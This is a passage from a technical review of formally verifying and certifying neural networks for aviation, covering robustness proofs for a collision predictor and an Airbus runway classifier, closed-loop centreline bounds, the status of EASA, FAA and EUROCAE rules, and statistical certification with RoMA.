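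The output unit uses the logistic function, which Venus can't handle, so the team applied the threshold to the weighted sum that enters the function. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a weighted sum of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, so Venus only had to check which side of 1.10 the sum stayed on.

The team tested 50 situations that led to a collision and 50 that did not, all of which the network had predicted correctly. For the safe situations, Venus proved every prediction stable at all radii up to 1.5. For the collisions, it proved 48 predictions stable at radii up to 0.5, 47 at 1 and 45 at 1.5. Each proof took less than a second.

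The unstable answers may not be mistakes, because changing the inputs can turn a collision into a near miss, which should change the network's answer. When the team varied one input at a time by up to 1, changing the vehicle's speed altered three of 50 answers, and changing each of the other inputs altered one. They suggested that a slower vehicle might no longer reach the aircraft's path in time. Running the simulator on the counterexamples could have shown which were real errors.

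This network has 256 ReLUs, slightly fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, so a solver could probably have checked it over whole regions, such as every situation in which a vehicle is standing on the runway ahead. Such a check would have verified an actual safety requirement, while the 100 local proofs cover only inputs near 100 simulated moments.

### An Airbus classifier under noise, brightness and contrast

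Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, tested changes closer to those that affect a camera outdoors. The team came from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and included Guy Katz, the lead author of *Reluplex*. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

Airbus had collected video from 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. The classifier labels a greyscale picture of one object near the runway as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The developers shrank each picture from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32, which removed 98% of the pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

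For noise, the researchers used the familiar box of radius $\epsilon$. They described the other two changes by formulas. If $x_{*,i}$ is a pixel in the original image and $x_i$ is the same pixel afterwards, then

$$\text{brightness:} \quad x_i = x_{*,i} + b, \qquad |b| \le \beta,$$

$$\text{contrast:} \quad x_i = \mu + c\,(x_{*,i} - \mu), \qquad |c - 1| \le \gamma.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean pixel value, 0.2585. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, a pixel of 0.6 can take any value between about 0.57 and 0.63, while a pixel equal to $\mu$ does not change.

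The researchers built these formulas into an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness, the layer adds one new input, $b$, to every pixel. Each pixel can also vary by $\epsilon$, so Marabou can check noise and brightness together. For contrast, the only input is $c$, and the original image supplies the layer's weights. This layer can't include noise because $c$ would then be multiplied by a pixel that also varies, and the verifier accepts only linear formulas.

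The researchers saved a lot of computation by using the result for one limit to infer results for others. An altered image that fools the network within one limit also does so within any larger limit, and a proof of robustness for one limit also covers every smaller one. For the nine contrast limits, they tested 0.5 first and then moved up or down, which took an average of 3.4 runs per image instead of nine. For noise and brightness, they used the same reasoning to answer 59% of the questions without a run.

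The totals below differ because the noise and brightness results leave out 48 images whose analysis would have taken more than 80 hours:

| Permitted change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
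| Contrast, 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues concluded that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. No network can be less robust to a brightness or contrast change than to noise of the same size, because a noise limit of 0.05, for example, also allows a uniform shift or a contrast change of 0.05. The size of the gap is more informative. Marabou proved 87% of the images robust to a brightness shift of half the range from black to white, but only 21% robust to noise a tenth as large.

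They attribute some noise to the camera's sensor and electronics. But the counterexamples are worst-case patterns rather than random ones, so they are poor evidence of how the classifier would perform with a noisy sensor.

Elboher and colleagues found the brightness and contrast results somewhat reassuring, because outdoor conditions are hard to predict. However, their formulas treat every pixel alike, so a shadow across half the picture or glare from a wet runway would need its own formula.

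The classifier also mislabelled about one in seven unaltered test images. Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products and is developing more robust ones. Elboher and colleagues expect that certification authorities may require confirmed robustness, and they call the limited scale of current verifiers a significant obstacle. They want to move on to larger networks with sharper images, and to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs.

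### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline from a camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and then stay there. Proofs about single images do not establish that it will, because the requirement concerns the aircraft's path over time.

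This is a closed-loop requirement, because each steering command changes what the camera sees next. A simplified version shows what a proof would involve. Let $p_k$ be the distance from the centreline after $k$ seconds and $e_k$ the error in the network's estimate, and suppose that the steering removes a fifth of the estimated distance every second:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k - 0.2\,(p_k + e_k) = 0.8\,p_k - 0.2\,e_k.$$

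If the error is never larger than $E$, it follows that

$$|p_k| \le 0.8^k\,|p_0| + (1 - 0.8^k)\,E.$$

For an aircraft that starts 8 metres from the centreline, the first term is 0.86 metres after 10 seconds. If $E$ is 0.7 metres, the second term is 0.62 metres, so the aircraft is within 1.48 metres of the centreline. The bound keeps falling after that, so the aircraft stays within 1.48 metres.

The requirement on the aircraft has now become a requirement on the network, whose estimate must be correct to within 0.7 metres in every image the camera might take up to 8 metres from the centreline. The 0.7-metre figure depends on the model of the aircraft, and a realistic model would also have to include heading, speed, wind and the delay before the steering responds.

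The set of possible images is harder to define. Moving the aircraft a metre sideways changes many pixels by far too much for the new image to fall within a small box around the original photograph. Verification therefore requires a camera model that computes the image from the aircraft's position, the light, the weather and the condition of the runway markings. Engineers could train a second network to generate such images and verify the two networks together, but the proof would then cover only the images that the generator can produce.

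Kouvaros and colleagues note that verifying a system's behaviour over time is often undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Tools therefore usually check a limited number of steps. This is enough to verify that an aircraft reaches the centreline within 10 seconds. Staying there has no time limit, so proving it requires an argument that carries over from each step to the next, like the one for the simulated car in a crosswind.

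Local robustness is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for this requirement. A network whose estimate was off by 2 metres in the same direction in every image could be perfectly robust, yet the aircraft would settle 2 metres from the centreline. A network that was wrong by 5 metres in one altered image would fail a robustness check, but in the simplified model that error would move the aircraft by only 1 metre, and the aircraft would correct its position using the following images.

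But local robustness can supply part of the argument. Suppose the estimate for a test image is accurate to 0.4 metres, and a verifier proves that sensor noise can shift it by at most another 0.3. The estimate then stays within the permitted 0.7 metres for that image and all its noisy versions. Its contribution to other aviation requirements varies:

| Requirement | What local robustness can support | What else it takes |
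|---|---|---|
| Tolerate small sensor errors | A proof around each tested input | A guaranteed limit on the sensor's error |
| Tolerate changes in light | A proof, if a formula describes the change | Formulas for shadow, glare and fog |
| Recognize obstacles correctly | Stable answers for tested images | Labelled data from representative flights |
| Report unfamiliar objects | Stable answers for objects already photographed | Evidence about objects that nobody has photographed |
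| Stay near the centreline | A limit on how far noise shifts the estimate | Models of the aircraft and camera |

### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first published research reports on design assurance for neural networks, then concept papers describing the evidence it expects from applicants. A NASA presentation lists the main problems that EASA's first guidelines tried to address, including the lack of any guarantee that a network is robust and has no unintended function.

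Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls standards such as DO-178 insufficient for developing AI-based systems. EASA's answer is learning assurance, a process it describes as W-shaped. In the conventional V-shaped process, engineers break requirements down into code and then test the code against those requirements. The W adds a middle stage in which developers train a network and verify it before they build the version that will run on the aircraft, which they must also verify.

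Repeating the check matters because developers often simplify a network to fit the hardware, and a proof for the original may not hold for a copy that rounds its numbers differently. EASA's design-assurance work has sections on whether a network's properties survive such changes and how to ensure they hold on the final platform.

Elboher and colleagues report that EASA considers formal verification tools a likely means of compliance, a way to show that a product meets a regulation. They add that EASA also regards these tools as limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express.

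EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that these methods can help to assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against several of the concept paper's objectives. The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case because the network's output only helps to schedule maintenance on the ground, and engineers know in advance how it should respond to many sensor readings. Nobody can define in the same way which images show a person on a runway.

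In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out the questions a regulator should ask an applicant, including how the applicant has verified that the model performs its intended function, generalizes to new data and is robust. The paper lists robustness testing among the evidence but does not mention formal proof, so manufacturers evidently have some choice of method.

The FAA published its plans in a 2024 roadmap. The roadmap separates networks that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, as NASA's guide did in 2002, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance, which emphasises model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring.

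### Drafts and rules in force

Since June 2019, industry experts have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. They work in group WG-114 of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and committee G-34 of SAE, its American counterpart. The standard will appear as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the group wants authorities to recognize it as a means of compliance. Its role would then be similar to that of DO-178 for ordinary software.

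EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft standard for comments in August 2025, and the annual report gave a publication target of the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

The same page lists Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products as the group's secretary. He is very probably the engineer who devised the grid method for fuel gauges, since the name is the same and Simmonds held the patents. If so, he was working on the certification of neural networks more than 25 years after his first patent application on the subject.

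EASA's AI rules are also still proposals. EASA published them in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. The Act has been in force since August 2024. The notice refers to the draft of ED-324, so the standard and the rules may eventually work together. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described that notice as still to come.

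| Document | What it is | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September |
| EASA's second notice | Proposed rules for particular areas | Not yet published in September 2026 |
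| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard | Draft in October 2026, due on 31 December |
| FAA guidance on machine learning | Guidance | In development |

None of these documents was a binding rule at its latest known date. Even after EASA adopts the first notice, it will cover only systems that assist people or work alongside them, such as a classifier that warns pilots about obstacles. It will not cover an aircraft that taxis without supervision. EASA has so far addressed that level of automation only in the proposed new issue of its concept paper, released in June (EASA, 2026).

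### A statistical certificate instead of a proof

Levy and Perl (2026) of the Hebrew University propose certifying networks by sampling in *Bounding the Black Box*. They make two objections to exact proofs. Exact verification is NP-complete, which they believe makes it impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units. It also requires access to the network's weights, which companies often keep secret.

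Both objections are weaker for aircraft than for AI products in general. Marabou handled networks with 8,000 ReLUs and Venus handled about 100,000 units, although they left many questions unanswered or covered only very small changes. A manufacturer that wants approval for its own network also has the weights.

Under the proposal, a regulator first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer then uses a tool called RoMA to estimate how often the network fails. RoMA makes random changes to one input and, after each change, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values fit a normal distribution, or can be rescaled to fit one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold.

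Modelling changes to a network's input as random partly suits aviation, because certification usually treats failures as random events. Random changes also describe the effects of a dirty lens or an ageing sensor better than an attacker's worst case does.

The normal curve lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few samples. Suppose the network's highest confidence in a wrong label averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value above 0.4 would then be more than six standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about one in a billion. But 1,000 samples will rarely include a value beyond four standard deviations, so the data can't confirm the far end of the curve, which the certificate depends on. If one change in a million caused a confident mistake, 1,000 samples would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the one-in-a-billion estimate would be too low by a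 factor of 1,000.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the values often failed the test for a normal distribution. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures, but they carry no formal guarantee when the assumption fails.

On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The estimates are accurate enough to compare two networks but far too coarse for the limit that Levy and Perl take from aviation, one failure in a billion per hour, because a 1% error is ten million times as large.

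To cover a whole category, such as every image of a pedestrian, a second tool called gRoMA averages the results for a random set of images and adds a safety margin from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Let $\delta$ be the permitted failure rate and $\alpha$ the risk of being misled. Even if the average failure rate in the sample is zero, the number of images must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}.$$

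For $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. At Zakrzewski's speed of 20 million evaluations a second, evaluating each image just once would take more than 3,600 years. His 2004 formula, for samples that either pass or fail, requires 4.6 billion samples without a failure, which would take about four minutes. Levy and Perl could replace their formula, so the large sample count is a flaw in their version, not in statistical certification itself.

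Their worked example is a car's automatic braking system, which has to detect pedestrians. They divide the permitted failure rate among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They report no measurements from a real braking system, and list certifying one as a priority for future work.
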